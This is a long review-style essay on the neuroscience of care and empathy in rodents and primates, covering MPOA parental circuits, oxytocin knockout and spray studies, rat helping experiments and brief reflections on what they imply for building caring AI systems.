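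Cao and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism. Hunger neurons elsewhere in the hypothalamus release a signalling molecule, neuropeptide Y, in the MPOA. It interferes with channels that keep MPOA neurons ready to fire, and mice are more likely to attack pups when these neurons are less active. When the team stimulated the connection from the hunger neurons to the MPOA for 30 minutes before introducing pups, all five well-fed mice in the group became aggressive. Stimulating it for 15 minutes did not have this effect. Blocking the channels with a drug also made well-fed mice attack.

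Between 32% and 70% of hungry females attacked pups, depending on the stage of their reproductive cycle. The proportion followed the ratio of progesterone to oestradiol rather than the level of either hormone alone. The hormones appear to set how many of the channels an MPOA neuron has, and therefore how easily neuropeptide Y can silence it. When the researchers deleted the oestradiol receptor in the MPOA, every hungry mouse attacked, compared with a predicted 40% for mice with normal receptors. But virgin females that have already spent time around pups don't attack them when hungry.

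This means that an animal's regulation of its own body affects some of the cells that make it care for others. The bodily account of empathy would lead us to look for roughly this kind of connection, but hungrier mice are more dangerous, which is the opposite of what we would hope for if we wanted need to produce kindness. Care could still have grown out of bodily regulation, since a motive can compete with the one it came from. But giving an agent its own needs could also give it reasons to neglect the needs of others.

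### Comforting a stressed adult

Fangmiao Sun, Kayla Lim and colleagues in Weizhe Hong's laboratory at UCLA tested whether parental cells also make mice kind to other adults, which none of these experiments had done. *Nature* published their paper, *Shared neural substrates of prosocial and parenting behaviors*, in March 2026. They put mice together with stressed adult companions and measured comforting by allogrooming, in which one animal grooms another.

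Mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults, according to UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others*. Neither general sociability nor a tendency to do more of everything, including self-directed behaviour, explained the relationship. The two behaviours might still use different neurons. Calm mice, for example, might be better at both.

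The team therefore looked at the cells and found that particular MPOA neurons became active when a mouse encountered a stressed adult. Manipulating the MPOA could also increase or decrease allogrooming. But this doesn't show that comforting uses parental neurons, because the MPOA contains many types of cell. The cells for comforting might sit next to those for parenting, so that anything done to the whole area would affect both.

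Activity-dependent labelling gets around this problem. Typically, neurons that fire strongly during a chosen period start to make a protein that lets researchers silence them later. Sun and colleagues labelled the neurons that were active while a mouse interacted with pups. When they silenced those neurons while the mouse was with a stressed adult, it comforted the adult less. They had selected the cells only for their response to pups, so this is good evidence that at least some parental cells contribute to comforting. An abstract of the work on Peking University's website describes the cells for the two behaviours as partially overlapping and functionally interdependent, which implies that parenting also relies on cells that are active during comforting.

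Increasing activity in a pathway from the MPOA to the VTA also increased both behaviours, and decreasing it reduced them. Dopamine rose in the nucleus accumbens whether the mouse was looking after a pup or comforting an adult, and both behaviours required this dopamine release. UCLA Health says this suggests that helping others is intrinsically rewarding.

That may be right, but dopamine release during both activities would by itself be weak evidence that they share a mechanism, because mice find many unrelated things rewarding. The common pathway from the MPOA is much better evidence. It also isn't clear what the mouse finds rewarding. It might be the other mouse's recovery, contact with a companion, or relief from its own discomfort, and any of these could lead it to groom its companion.

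### How much do the cells overlap?

"Partially overlapping" could mean that the two behaviours share nearly all their cells or only a few. An earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues gives a rough benchmark. When a neuron switches on the gene c-fos, the RNA appears first in the nucleus and later in the rest of the cell, so researchers can check both places to tell which cells were active in each of two episodes a short time apart. In the MPOA, the overlap was about 70% when mice did the same thing twice, but only 20 to 30% when males mated in one episode and cared for pups in the other. Since even repeating one behaviour doesn't activate exactly the same cells, we shouldn't expect 100% for parenting and comforting. Different methods will give different figures, but an overlap near 70% would suggest that the MPOA responds to a stressed adult much as it does to a pup.

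Mating also shows that a modest overlap can establish little. Mating and parenting use largely different MPOA cells, yet killing the galanin cells made males mount females for less time, so interfering with the cells for one behaviour can affect another. Jamieson and Kohl think that findings like Sun and colleagues' count against the idea that each social behaviour has its own circuit. Many behaviours may share components, with the situation and the animal's internal state determining which components become active together. If so, parenting and comforting may be less special a pair than the headline result suggests, and it would help to know whether comforting overlaps with parenting more than it does with mating.

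There is also an apparent conflict with the earlier work on galanin cells. Kohl and colleagues found that these cells were very active when mice interacted with pups but barely active with adults. Stimulating the cells' branches to the periaqueductal gray and the VTA didn't change how mice treated adults. If galanin cells are the core of the parental circuit, one might expect them to do more during comforting.

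But the adults in those experiments were ordinary intruders, and a galanin cell might respond to an adult only when it is in distress. Alternatively, comforting might depend on other MPOA cells. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, galanin cells made up only about 33 to 44% of the MPOA neurons active during parenting, so many other parental cells could respond to stressed adults. Recording from galanin cells while a mouse grooms a stressed companion should distinguish these possibilities. If the galanin cells don't fire, then comforting uses parts of the parental circuit without its best-known cells.

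Comforting also involves regions other than the MPOA. *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* lists the anterior cingulate cortex and the medial amygdala among the other areas that regulate allogrooming. *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a vasopressin-sensitive route from the amygdala to the VTA. The shared cells are probably part of a larger system, much of which may have no special connection with parenting.

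### Other mammals and the order of evolution

Evidence for the MPOA's role in parenting extends beyond laboratory mice. Jamieson and Kohl note that damage to the MPOA impairs care in rats, sheep and marmosets. Some male African striped mice lick pups and keep them warm, while others ignore or attack them. Neuroscience News reports that MPOA neurons became more active when males of this species came across a pup.

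Marmosets are the most informative of these species for thinking about humans, because they are primates and cooperative breeders. In *A calcitonin receptor-expressing subregion of the medial preoptic area* (2022), Kazutaka Shinozuka and colleagues linked a part of the MPOA whose cells carry receptors for the hormone calcitonin to how well marmosets tolerate infants that aren't their own. Mice have MPOA neurons with the same receptor, which become active when females care for their own or another female's pups, and silencing them disrupts maternal behaviour. So the similarity between mice and marmosets extends to the type of cell. These findings all concern infant care, however. Testing whether the cells are also involved in comforting would mean silencing them in a marmoset and seeing how it treats a distressed adult.

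UCLA Health presents Sun and colleagues' results as the first direct neural evidence that the drive to help others may have originated in parental care. The results do remove one serious objection, since it would be hard to argue that parenting or comforting grew out of the other if they used entirely separate cells. But shared cells in a living mouse can't show which behaviour came first. Ancestral mammals might have had a circuit for approaching and grooming companions, which mothers later used more intensively with their young. Or both behaviours might have developed from something older, such as the reproductive circuits to which Kuroda and colleagues trace parenting.

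The better reason to think that parenting came first is that maternal care is universal in mammals, whereas far fewer species are known to comfort adults. This argument doesn't depend on the mouse experiments, but they suggest a plausible way for comforting to have evolved from parenting. If some parental cells began responding to distressed adults, those cells would already have been connected to the reward system.

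It's harder to find out whether human concern works the same way. Jamieson and Kohl cite brain scans in which infants' faces, cries and other cues activated the VTA and the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, in human mothers. The response was often stronger for a mother's own infant. But each point in a brain scan averages the activity of a great many neurons, so a scan can't show whether someone comforting a friend uses the same cells that would respond to a baby.

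## Is oxytocin the chemical basis of care?

Newspapers often call oxytocin the "love hormone", and where the brain makes it seems to fit the name. The part of the mouse MPOA that becomes most active after a mouse cares for pups also contains a large cluster of neurons that make oxytocin. If oxytocin produced care, an AI designer might be able to copy one signal instead of a whole circuit.

However, *Oxytocin Facilitates Allomaternal Behavior under Stress in Laboratory Mice* (Tsuneoka, Yoshihara and colleagues, 2022) examined virgin females that had just cared for pups and found that almost none of the active cells made oxytocin. Roughly 40% of the active cells in this cluster have the calcitonin receptor, like the parental cells that mice and marmosets share. So the oxytocin neurons lie among the cells that respond to pups, but in a virgin female they are mostly inactive. They may still matter,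 because only about 1% of the oxytocin neurons in a neighbouring region show the same sign of activity when female rats meet, yet those neurons promote social contact.

### A hormone and a local signal

Oxytocin is a chain of nine amino acids. According to *Reunion with a peer partner reduces PVN oxytocin neuron immunoreactivity*, neurons in two parts of the hypothalamus, the paraventricular and supraoptic nuclei, produce it and release it into the brain and the bloodstream. In the blood it acts as a hormone, making the uterus contract during birth and the breast release milk when an infant suckles. In the brain it acts more locally, because nerve fibres carry it to particular regions, where it affects only cells that have a receptor for it.

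Oxytocin mostly changes how strongly its target cells respond to their other inputs. Neuroscientists call such a chemical a modulator. *Dissecting social decision-making* describes an example from mice, in which oxytocin acts on the left auditory cortex and makes a pup's distress call stand out, which helps the mother retrieve the pup. Oxytocin doesn't contain instructions for carrying a pup or for making milk. The mother still has to hear the call, and other circuits have to move her legs and jaws.

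The same molecule can therefore have different effects in different parts of the brain. In *Social selectivity and social motivation in voles*, Beery reports that prairie voles with more oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens worked harder to reach a familiar partner, while those with more in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis were more likely to attack. These are only correlations, but we would expect them if the receiving circuit determined the behaviour.

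Vasopressin makes oxytocin's role in care harder to study. The two molecules differ in just two of their nine amino acids, and each can activate the other's receptors, so a drug meant to block or imitate one may also affect the other.

### Voles that console their companions

The best evidence that oxytocin matters for empathic concern comes from prairie voles, small North American rodents that form lasting pairs and raise their pups together. In *Oxytocin-dependent consolation behavior in rodents* (2016), Burkett, Andari and colleagues separated two voles that lived together. Over 24 minutes, one vole either sat alone or heard five tones, each paired with a mild electric shock to the feet. The researchers then returned it to its companion, which had neither received shocks nor seen any.

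The companion groomed the shocked vole sooner and for longer than it did after an ordinary separation. Across 13 experiments, the grooming typically began within a minute and lasted at least ten minutes. It also seemed to reduce the shocked vole's anxiety. Shocked voles that rested alone for five minutes afterwards avoided the exposed arms of a raised maze, a standard sign of anxiety in rodents. Those that spent the five minutes with their companion behaved like voles that had never been shocked.

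The shocked voles were upset too, but they didn't groom their companions more than usual, which suggests the grooming wasn't just a nervous habit of upset voles. Observers didn't groom shocked strangers more either, so they weren't just reacting to the smell of fear. Meadow voles, a closely related species that doesn't form pairs, didn't increase their grooming even for a shocked cage mate.

Burkett and colleagues then injected observers with a drug that blocks the oxytocin receptor. When they injected it into the fluid-filled spaces of the brain, the voles groomed their companions the normal amount after an ordinary separation but no longer groomed them more after the shocks. To narrow down where oxytocin acts, the team looked for regions that were more active in the presence of a shocked companion. They found one in the anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers have linked to empathy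 in humans. Blocking the receptor there eliminated the consolation, but blocking it in the neighboring prelimbic cortex, which also has many oxytocin receptors, had no effect.

This is a strong result, partly because the drug did not affect ordinary grooming, but we can't tell from it which step failed. A vole without oxytocin signalling in the cingulate might not notice that its companion is upset, might notice but not be affected, or might be affected but not act. The observer's level of the stress hormone corticosterone rose and closely tracked the shocked vole's when a clear barrier with holes kept the two apart, but it did not rise when there was no barrier. Consoling may therefore have calmed the consoler as well, and the experiment can't separate concern for the companion from relief of the observer's own distress.

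Serotonin, the signalling molecule that many antidepressants act on, affects consolation at this site as well as oxytocin does. In mandarin voles, which also form pairs, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Dorsal raphe nucleus to anterior cingulate cortex 5-HTergic neural circuit modulates consolation*, reduced consoling by shutting off the cingulate's supply of serotonin. The review *Role of oxytocin in the control of stress and food intake* reports that oxytocin receptors in the cingulate contribute to consoling in this species too. A designer who found only one of these chemicals would think the circuit was simpler than it is.

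### Tipping the balance between care and attack

Virgin mandarin voles of either sex may look after an unfamiliar pup or try to kill it, so they are useful for testing whether oxytocin shifts an animal from one response to the other. In *PVN-mPFC OT projections modulate pup-directed pup care or attacking*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) first compared oxytocin neurons in the paraventricular nucleus of voles that had cared for a pup and voles that had attacked one. In females, about 14% of these neurons were active during care and 7% during an attack, compared with 11% and 3% in males. Each group had only four voles, but the difference was in the same direction in both sexes.

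The team then controlled the neurons with light. In voles that usually attacked, activating the neurons delayed the attack, and silencing them made it come sooner. Males that already cared for pups reached and retrieved them sooner when the neurons were activated, and crouched over them for longer. Activation didn't change how caring females behaved, perhaps because they were already quicker than the males. Silencing the neurons had no significant effect on caring voles of either sex.

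The oxytocin neurons can influence how a vole responds to a pup when its response is uncertain, but an established habit of care seems to continue without them. Measurements of oxytocin in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in making decisions, are consistent with this. Oxytocin rose when a vole approached or retrieved a pup and fell when the vole attacked. The rise was largest at the first approach and got smaller afterwards, and an object of about the same size and shape as a pup produced no change. In the light experiments, activating the oxytocin neurons isn't quite the same as adding oxytocin, because these neurons release other signalling molecules too.

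Tsuneoka and colleagues tested whether mice need oxytocin to care for pups by breeding two kinds of mice. One kind lacked the oxytocin receptor and the two main vasopressin receptors in the brain. The other lacked oxytocin itself, the same two vasopressin receptors and a third signalling molecule that the neighbouring neurons make. In a quiet home cage, both kinds treated pups almost exactly as their littermates did. Mothers retrieved pups normally and let them suckle, but released no milk, so their litters starved unless someone else fed them. The mice apparently did not need oxytocin to want to look after pups, although mothers did need it to release milk.

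The results changed when the researchers stressed virgin females by confining them in a ventilated tube for 30 minutes immediately before giving them pups. Females without the oxytocin receptor now retrieved fewer pups than other females. Three of them also attacked pups, although that difference could have been chance. They were no more anxious than other mice in standard tests, and their stress hormone rose by a normal amount, so stress seems to have interfered with their care of pups in particular. Also removing one of the vasopressin receptors eliminated the problem, which suggests that the two systems have opposing effects and that the balance between them matters more than the level of either.

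Caring for pups is easy in a quiet cage with plenty of food. In the wild, an animal has to care for them even when it is hungry or frightened, and oxytocin may matter mainly then. The home-cage results therefore don't show that oxytocin has nothing to do with care.

### Prairie voles without the receptor

Before 2023, most neuroscientists would have said that prairie voles need oxytocin to form a pair bond. Infusing it into the brain made voles bond without mating. Blocking its receptor with drugs prevented bonding, as did using a virus to reduce the number of receptors in the nucleus accumbens. Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, tested this by editing the receptor gene in vole embryos. They bred three lines of voles, each with a different disabling mutation, and confirmed that a radioactive compound that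 normally binds to the receptor did not bind in these voles.

After a week with a mate, each vole could choose between that mate and a stranger of the opposite sex. Males and females of all three lines lacking the oxytocin receptor spent more time huddling with their mate than with the stranger, much as normal voles did. Most also attacked strangers more than mates, although males of one line did not clearly differ in this way. Voles from the two lines tested as parents spent as much time as normal parents in the nest and in contact with their pups. Mothers without the receptor raised fewer and lighter pups, probably because they released less milk. Still, many of their pups survived to weaning, whereas mouse pups whose mothers lack the receptor all die.

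This is weaker evidence about empathy than it may seem, because Berendzen and colleagues did not test whether these voles console a companion, and an animal can be attached to a mate without responding to the mate's distress. Kitano, Yamagishi and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing that response in *Helping behavior in prairie voles*. Their voles could open a door to let a companion escape from water, and they got faster over repeated sessions, but only if the companion was soaked. Voles without the oxytocin receptor learned this less well and showed less interest in the soaked animal.

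Later work on the receptorless voles suggests that oxytocin affects how quickly attachments form and how exclusive they are. *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles* (Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that normal females preferred their mate after six hours together and normal males after five days. Voles without the receptor showed no preference at those times, but females did after one day and males after seven. Even once they had bonded, females without the receptor were friendlier to unfamiliar males than normal females were.

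A follow-up from the same San Francisco laboratory, *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues, 2026), only partly matches the earlier results. In this study of the same mutation, all ten females without the receptor preferred their mate after six hours. They also avoided strange males, roughly the opposite of what Sharma and colleagues saw. The males' results were closer to the earlier account. After five days, all the normal males preferred their mates, but of nine males without the receptor, five preferred their mate, three preferred the stranger, and one had no strong preference. With groups this small, I would not put much weight on any claim about how the effect differs between the sexes.

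The effects on friendship look clearer. In *Oxytocin receptor absence reduces selectivity in peer relationships*, Alexis Black, Annaliese Beery and colleagues (2025) studied bonds between voles that were not mates. According to Robert Sanders's account for the University of California, normal voles came to prefer a cage mate within a day, while those without the oxytocin receptor took up to a week. The researchers then put established pairs into a set of connected chambers with other voles. Normal voles stayed near their friends at first and only later mixed with strangers, while those without the receptor mixed immediately, as if they had arrived alone.

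In a third experiment, voles pressed a lever to reach another animal. Normal females pressed more for a friend or a mate than for a stranger. Females without the receptor pressed more for a mate than for a stranger, but not more for a friend. They were also less aggressive towards strangers. Beery concludes that oxytocin affects whom a vole is social with more than how social it is. But the paper also reports that voles without the receptor found company in general less rewarding, so oxytocin probably affects more than the choice between individuals.

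This finding is slightly awkward for someone who wants an AI that cares about people. If oxytocin mainly makes animals prefer those they already know, more of it could make them less kind to everyone else.

### Does the brain make up for the missing gene?

The knockout studies don't show that a normal adult vole can bond without oxytocin receptors, because a vole that never had them may have developed another way of bonding as it grew. The neuroscientist Zoe Donaldson, who was not involved in the friendship study, made this point in The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships*. Such compensation would explain why drugs that block the receptor in adults prevent bonding but deleting the gene doesn't.

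Researchers have looked for the most likely substitutes for the missing oxytocin receptor and mostly not found them. Berendzen and colleagues saw no increase in the production of oxytocin or vasopressin, and no change in one vasopressin receptor in the few animals they checked. Black and colleagues electrically stimulated slices of the nucleus accumbens and found that those from voles without the oxytocin receptor released less oxytocin than normal, from fewer sites. Vasopressin is even less likely to have compensated in Tsuneoka and colleagues' mice, which lacked its receptors too.

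But the voles could still have compensated for the missing receptor in ways other than the few already ruled out. Sharma and colleagues found changes in the activity of many genes in the nucleus accumbens, including genes involved in brain development, so these voles' brains may well be organised differently. The small amount of oxytocin that the voles still release could also act through vasopressin receptors, as the laboratory's head, Devanand Manoli, told The Transmitter. It's equally possible that the older drug experiments were misleading, since a drug that blocks several receptors at once could prevent bonding even if losing only the oxytocin receptor would not. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to let voles grow up normally and then delete the receptor in adulthood, ideally in one brain region at a time. They could also delete it in the anterior cingulate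 to see whether consolation disappears, as it did with the drug.

If the compensation reply is right, normal adult voles may still use oxytocin to bond, but a developing brain can reach nearly the same behaviour without it. A designer building a machine from scratch is in roughly the same position as that developing brain, and has even less reason to think that anything like oxytocin is essential.

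### What nasal sprays do to people

Researchers can't delete the receptor in humans, so they usually ask people to inhale oxytocin. Michael Kosfeld and colleagues' *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (2005) made the method famous. Each man in the role of investor could send some or all of his money to a stranger. The experimenters tripled whatever he sent, and the stranger could return any amount. Of 29 investors who had inhaled oxytocin, 13 sent everything, compared with 6 of 29 who had inhaled a placebo. Oxytocin made no difference when a random draw rather than a person determined the return, which suggested that it increased trust rather than a general willingness to take risks.

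The result has not replicated well. Gideon Nave, Colin Camerer and Michael McCullough (2015), in *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?*, combined the attempts to repeat it and found an average effect close to zero. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues (2020), including Ernst Fehr, one of the original researchers, then tested 677 men in *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust*. They published their plan beforehand and found no overall effect. Oxytocin may have increased trust among men who were not very trusting to begin with, but this appeared in only one of the two conditions, and the team had not planned to test for it.

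René Hurlemann and colleagues (2010) gave 48 men oxytocin or a placebo and showed them emotional photographs. The men who had oxytocin reported feeling more for the people in the pictures but were no better at identifying their emotions, so oxytocin seemed to increase affective but not cognitive empathy. A meta-analysis by Jenni Leppänen and colleagues (2017), which covered only cognitive empathy, found that a single dose slightly improved healthy people's recognition of basic emotions, especially fear, but did not significantly affect their ability to work out what others think.

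One problem is that positive results are easier to publish. Anthony Lane and colleagues (2016) reviewed their own laboratory's work, including unpublished results, and reported that eight studies with 453 people had mostly not produced the expected results. Only one of the five papers they had published from this work reported a null result. Someone who read only the published papers would have thought oxytocin spray worked much better than it did.

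Longer treatment has also been disappointing. Linmarie Sikich and colleagues (2021) gave 290 children and adolescents with autism either oxytocin or a placebo for 24 weeks, and the oxytocin group's social behaviour improved no more than the placebo group's. Berendzen and colleagues describe the results of the clinical trials overall as mixed.

None of this shows that the oxytocin made in people's own brains is unimportant, because a spray imitates it poorly. *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding* lists three problems with giving oxytocin from outside: it breaks down quickly, little of it gets into the brain, and it also acts on other receptors. The spray may still have some effect, since *Role of oxytocin in the control of stress and food intake* cites studies in which it raised activity in the human prefrontal cortex and lowered it in the amygdala.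 But it can't copy the timing that Li and colleagues saw in voles, where oxytocin rose in one brain region as the animal approached a pup and fell when it attacked.

The effects of an oxytocin spray also seem to depend on who the other person is. In experiments by Carsten De Dreu and colleagues, oxytocin made men more generous to members of their own group but not to outsiders. Beery sees a parallel with her voles.

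### What an artificial version would need

Suppose a programmer wants to give a machine something like oxytocin. The machine's score might be *S* + *gC*, where *S* covers its other tasks, *C* goes up when somebody in distress recovers, and *g*, the artificial oxytocin, sets how much *C* counts. If the programmer hasn't worked out how to define *C*, raising *g* achieves nothing. If *C* covers only the machine's owner, raising *g* makes the machine more devoted to the owner and possibly worse for everybody else. Defining *C* is the hard part, and the biology of oxytocin offers little help with it.

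The evidence on oxytocin is a bit more informative about *g*. Something has to raise *g* at the right moment, so the machine needs a way to detect when somebody is in distress, just as a vole's brain has to distinguish a pup from an object of the same size. The results from stressed mice suggest that a variable *g* would be worth having when *S* becomes urgent, because a machine with a fixed *g* could then start to neglect people. Raising *g* would be one way to prevent this. With no competing demands, a fixed value might be enough.

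## How does another's distress become a reason to help?

Oxytocin can strengthen or weaken an animal's response to distress, but something else has to produce that response. The animal's brain first has to give a companion's squeak some importance, and even then the animal might run away rather than help.

The best-known theory of how one animal's distress comes to matter to another is the perception-action model, from Preston and de Waal's *Empathy: Its ultimate and proximate bases* (2002).

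### Using one's own feelings to read another's

Suppose a woman sees a friend shut his finger in a car door. According to Preston and de Waal's model, the sight activates patterns of brain activity that she acquired partly through her own injuries. These patterns, which they call representations, cover the pain, the situation and the friend himself, and involve many brain regions. They also connect to the areas that control her muscles and internal organs, so she winces and may snatch back her own hand. This happens automatically if she is paying attention and nothing inhibits the response. The reactivation is usually partial, so her own finger needn't hurt.

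An animal can't respond to another's distress without perceiving it. Preston and de Waal describe a deaf chimpanzee at a zoo who lost one infant after another despite being intensely interested in them. She couldn't hear the soft calls an infant makes when its mother is sitting on it or holding it the wrong way.

The model extends an older idea about movement. Some neurons in a macaque's brain fire both when the monkey grasps an object and when it sees someone else do so, which suggests that the brain uses some of the same machinery to perceive an action and to perform it. Preston and de Waal think brains evolved to link perception to action for basic tasks, such as ducking when something flies at one's head. The link then helped animals in groups react to danger together, and mammals only later used it to look after their young. That order fits the zebrafish, which catch fear from one another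 but abandon their eggs.

The model also predicts that the woman will react more strongly if she knows the man well, if he is similar to her, or if she has shut her own finger in a door. A 1964 experiment fits two of these predictions. Rhesus monkeys learned to pull two chains for food, one of which gave twice as much as the other. The researchers then made the chain that gave more food shock another monkey as well. Two-thirds of the monkeys came to prefer the other chain. Of the rest, one stopped pulling either chain for 5 days and another for 12. Monkeys were more likely to go hungry like this if they knew the victim or had received shocks themselves.

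Other theories predict these effects too. A monkey that has been shocked may have learned that another's screams signal danger to itself, and any animal that depends on its allies has a reason to treat them better than strangers. Some of Church's rats had never been shocked, and they also stopped pressing the lever. But they soon got used to the other rat's shocks, so learning accounts for some of the effect.

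De Waal later arranged the forms of empathy like a Russian doll. *Empathy in Nonhumans* lists the layers as emotional contagion, sympathetic concern and empathetic perspective-taking. Contagion, or state matching, is the innermost layer. Concern adds an interest in the other's condition, as when a chimpanzee puts an arm around the loser of a fight. Perspective-taking lets the helper work out what the other needs, which may be a tool rather than comfort. Heyes (2018) instead divides empathy into two systems. The first, like contagion, is automatic, and a wince, a scream or even a verbal description can trigger it.

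The Russian-doll model holds that the outer layers always depend at least partly on the inner one. People with psychopathy seem to be a counterexample, because they can work out what others feel while sharing little of it. Defenders of the model can reply that these people still use their own representations of pain, but too weakly to feel anything. That may be true, but it makes the model much harder to test, because it would then hold whether or not people felt anything. Recording from individual cells is a better test than checking whether people share a feeling.

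### Cells that respond to both kinds of pain

Brain scans show that the human anterior cingulate cortex responds both to a person's own pain and to someone else's, but different cells could be responsible for each response. In *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019) recorded from the corresponding region in rats. A few weeks earlier, the rats had received foot shocks paired with a tone, so they knew what shocks were like and feared the tone. During the recordings, each rat watched another rat get shocks, felt a painfully hot laser on its own paw or tail, and heard the tone again.

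The team followed 84 cells through all three conditions, and 59 responded to the other rat's shocks. Of those 59, 28 also responded to the laser and 14 to the tone, including 3 that responded to both. So the cells that also responded to the rat's own experience usually responded to pain rather than fear.

The cells also carried information about how bad the pain was. Carrillo and colleagues trained a program to estimate the strength of the other rat's shock from the observer's brain activity. Without further training, the program could also estimate the strength of the laser on the observer's own body fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66 between the estimated and actual strengths. But a program trained on the observer's own pain couldn't estimate the strength of the other rat's shock unless the team restricted it to 11 cells that clearly responded to both. Only part of the cingulate's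 activity during pain therefore seems to recur when a rat watches another in pain, much as we would expect from the perception-action model.

The observers' cells fired most when the shocked rat squeaked and jumped. They also fired when the laser made the observers pull back their paws without squeaking, so they weren't simply detecting squeaks. Carrillo and colleagues suspect that a rat in pain hears itself squeak and so learns to associate the sound with the feeling. This would explain why rats freeze little at another's shocks until they have had some experience of shocks themselves, and it implies that a brain could learn state matching without having it built in. The team has not tested the idea but proposes a test. If it is right, rats that have experienced only the laser, which doesn't make them squeak, should respond less to another rat's shocks.

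To test whether the cingulate affects how a rat responds to another's pain, the researchers silenced it with a drug in six rats and gave eight others salt water. Rats with a silenced cingulate froze much less when they watched another rat receive shocks, but just as much when they heard the tone. The region is therefore necessary for catching distress in this situation, but not for fear in general. In Han and colleagues' study of danger signals between rats, silencing the observer's cingulate also made the shocked rat freeze less. The observers don't appear to be merely copying movements. *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* notes that the two animals don't freeze at exactly the same moments, and that observers don't copy the other animal's jumping.

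The drug silenced every cell in the area, however, so we can't be sure the effect came from the cells that respond to both kinds of pain. Carrillo and colleagues call their finding emotional contagion rather than empathy, and the observers did not help.

### The same distress can lead to helping or hiding

A rat may help another rat in distress or withdraw from it. In 1962, Rice and Gainer hung a rat in the air by a harness, and another rat pressed a bar that lowered it to the floor, then stayed close to it. Two years later, Rice gave rats a bar that would stop another rat's electric shocks. They retreated to the farthest corner and crouched there motionless instead of pressing it, perhaps because the squealing, jumping victim upset them too much.

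The second victim received less help than the first, which suggests that catching distress is not enough to produce help. Fadok (2026) argues in *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving* that shared distress leads to helping only when it is coupled to brain systems that motivate an animal and select a suitable action. A good test therefore needs an action that helps and a way to change how upset the helper gets.

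In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) found that most rats learned to free a trapped cagemate. They shut one rat in a narrow plastic tube and let its cagemate roam outside. The free rat could tip over the tube's door, but nobody taught it how. Rats that learned to do so took about a week on average. By the end of the 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats were regularly freeing their cagemates within minutes. When the tube was empty or contained a toy rat, only 5 of 40 rats regularly opened it, even though some of those with an empty tube had a free cagemate on the other side of a screen.

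Some rats also had a second tube containing five chocolate chips. They opened both tubes about equally quickly, and the released companion got some of the chocolate in about half the sessions. The free rat could have opened the chocolate tube first and eaten all the chips, so it seems to have valued releasing its companion roughly as much as chocolate, which it clearly liked.

The rats might instead have wanted company. To test this, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues took nine rats that had already learned to open the door and changed the tube so that the trapped rat escaped into a separate arena. The nine rats kept opening the door for their cagemates for nearly a month, but stopped opening it when the tube was empty. This is good evidence that they didn't need immediate contact as a reward. However, all nine had learned to open the door when doing so led to contact, so the test doesn't show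 whether they would have learned without that reward.

Later studies have not settled the dispute. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, first taught rats to open the door. The rats then opened it sooner and more often when the tube held a cagemate than when it was empty, which confirms the basic finding but doesn't show why the rats did it. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* attributes similar behaviour to interest in the tube itself. Rats also differ a lot from one another. In *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Individual Variability in Rat Helping Behavior*, only 14 of 32 came to open the door regularly. Rats also help familiar strains of rat more than unfamiliar ones. Newen (2026), in *Animal empathy reconsidered*, still lists the door-opening among the highly debated cases.

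### What happens when the helper is less upset?

If a rat frees its trapped cagemate because the cagemate's distress upsets it, calming the rat should make it less likely to help. In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016) gave the free rats midazolam, a sedative that reduces anxiety. Rats on the higher of two doses freed their cagemate in an average of 1 of the 12 sessions, compared with 4 for rats injected with salt water and nearly 6 for rats that had no injection.

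Sedated rats could still open the door. When the tube held chocolate, rats on the same dose opened it in 5 of 12 sessions. Surprisingly, rats injected with salt water opened it in only 2, possibly because the injections made them nervous and the drug may also make food taste better. The rats tested with chocolate were also alone, so the two situations differed in more than what was in the tube.

Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues conclude that rats help because they share the trapped rat's distress. They also argue that a rat seeking company would have opened the door with or without midazolam. This second argument is weaker because drugs of this type can reduce oxytocin signalling, so midazolam may have made company less appealing. Nobuya Sato and colleagues provide better evidence against the company explanation. In their experiment, rats opened a door for a rat in a pool of water but not for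 one in the same pool when it was dry, although both were equally available as company.

In the same study, the rats with the largest stress responses were the slowest to help. The researchers taped the tube shut for 40 minutes and measured how much the free rats' corticosterone, a stress hormone, rose. Over the next 12 days, they let the same rats open the door. Differences in the hormone response accounted for about half the variation in how quickly the rats opened it.

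Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues propose that helping is most likely at a moderate level of stress. Too little gives the rat no reason to act, and too much interferes with helping, as it may have done for the rats crouching in the corner in 1964. This is plausible, but the evidence about too little stress and the evidence about too much come from different measures, and a rat with low corticosterone may still be anxious. A drug that blocks adrenaline's effects outside the brain, such as a racing heart, did not change helping, which suggests that midazolam acted inside the brain.

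### A path from shared stress to comforting

The rat experiments suggest that an animal's own distress contributes to helping, but they don't show how. Geng and colleagues traced a likely route in mice. They injected one mouse with melittin, the main pain-causing substance in bee venom, in the back of the neck, where a cagemate could reach but the mouse itself couldn't. When the two met again, the cagemate groomed the injured mouse vigorously for about 15 minutes and spent more than a quarter of that time licking the injection site. It did much less if the researchers had mixed a local anaesthetic into the injection, so it was responding to the pain and not just to the smell of venom or a puncture wound.

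Comforting seemed to help both animals. After half an hour together, mice that had groomed more had less corticosterone in their blood, and so did the mice they had groomed. The two animals' levels also matched closely, which might be because one caught the other's stress or because the same grooming calmed them both. But these are correlations, and in light of the rats, we might wonder whether grooming reduces stress or calmer mice are better at grooming.

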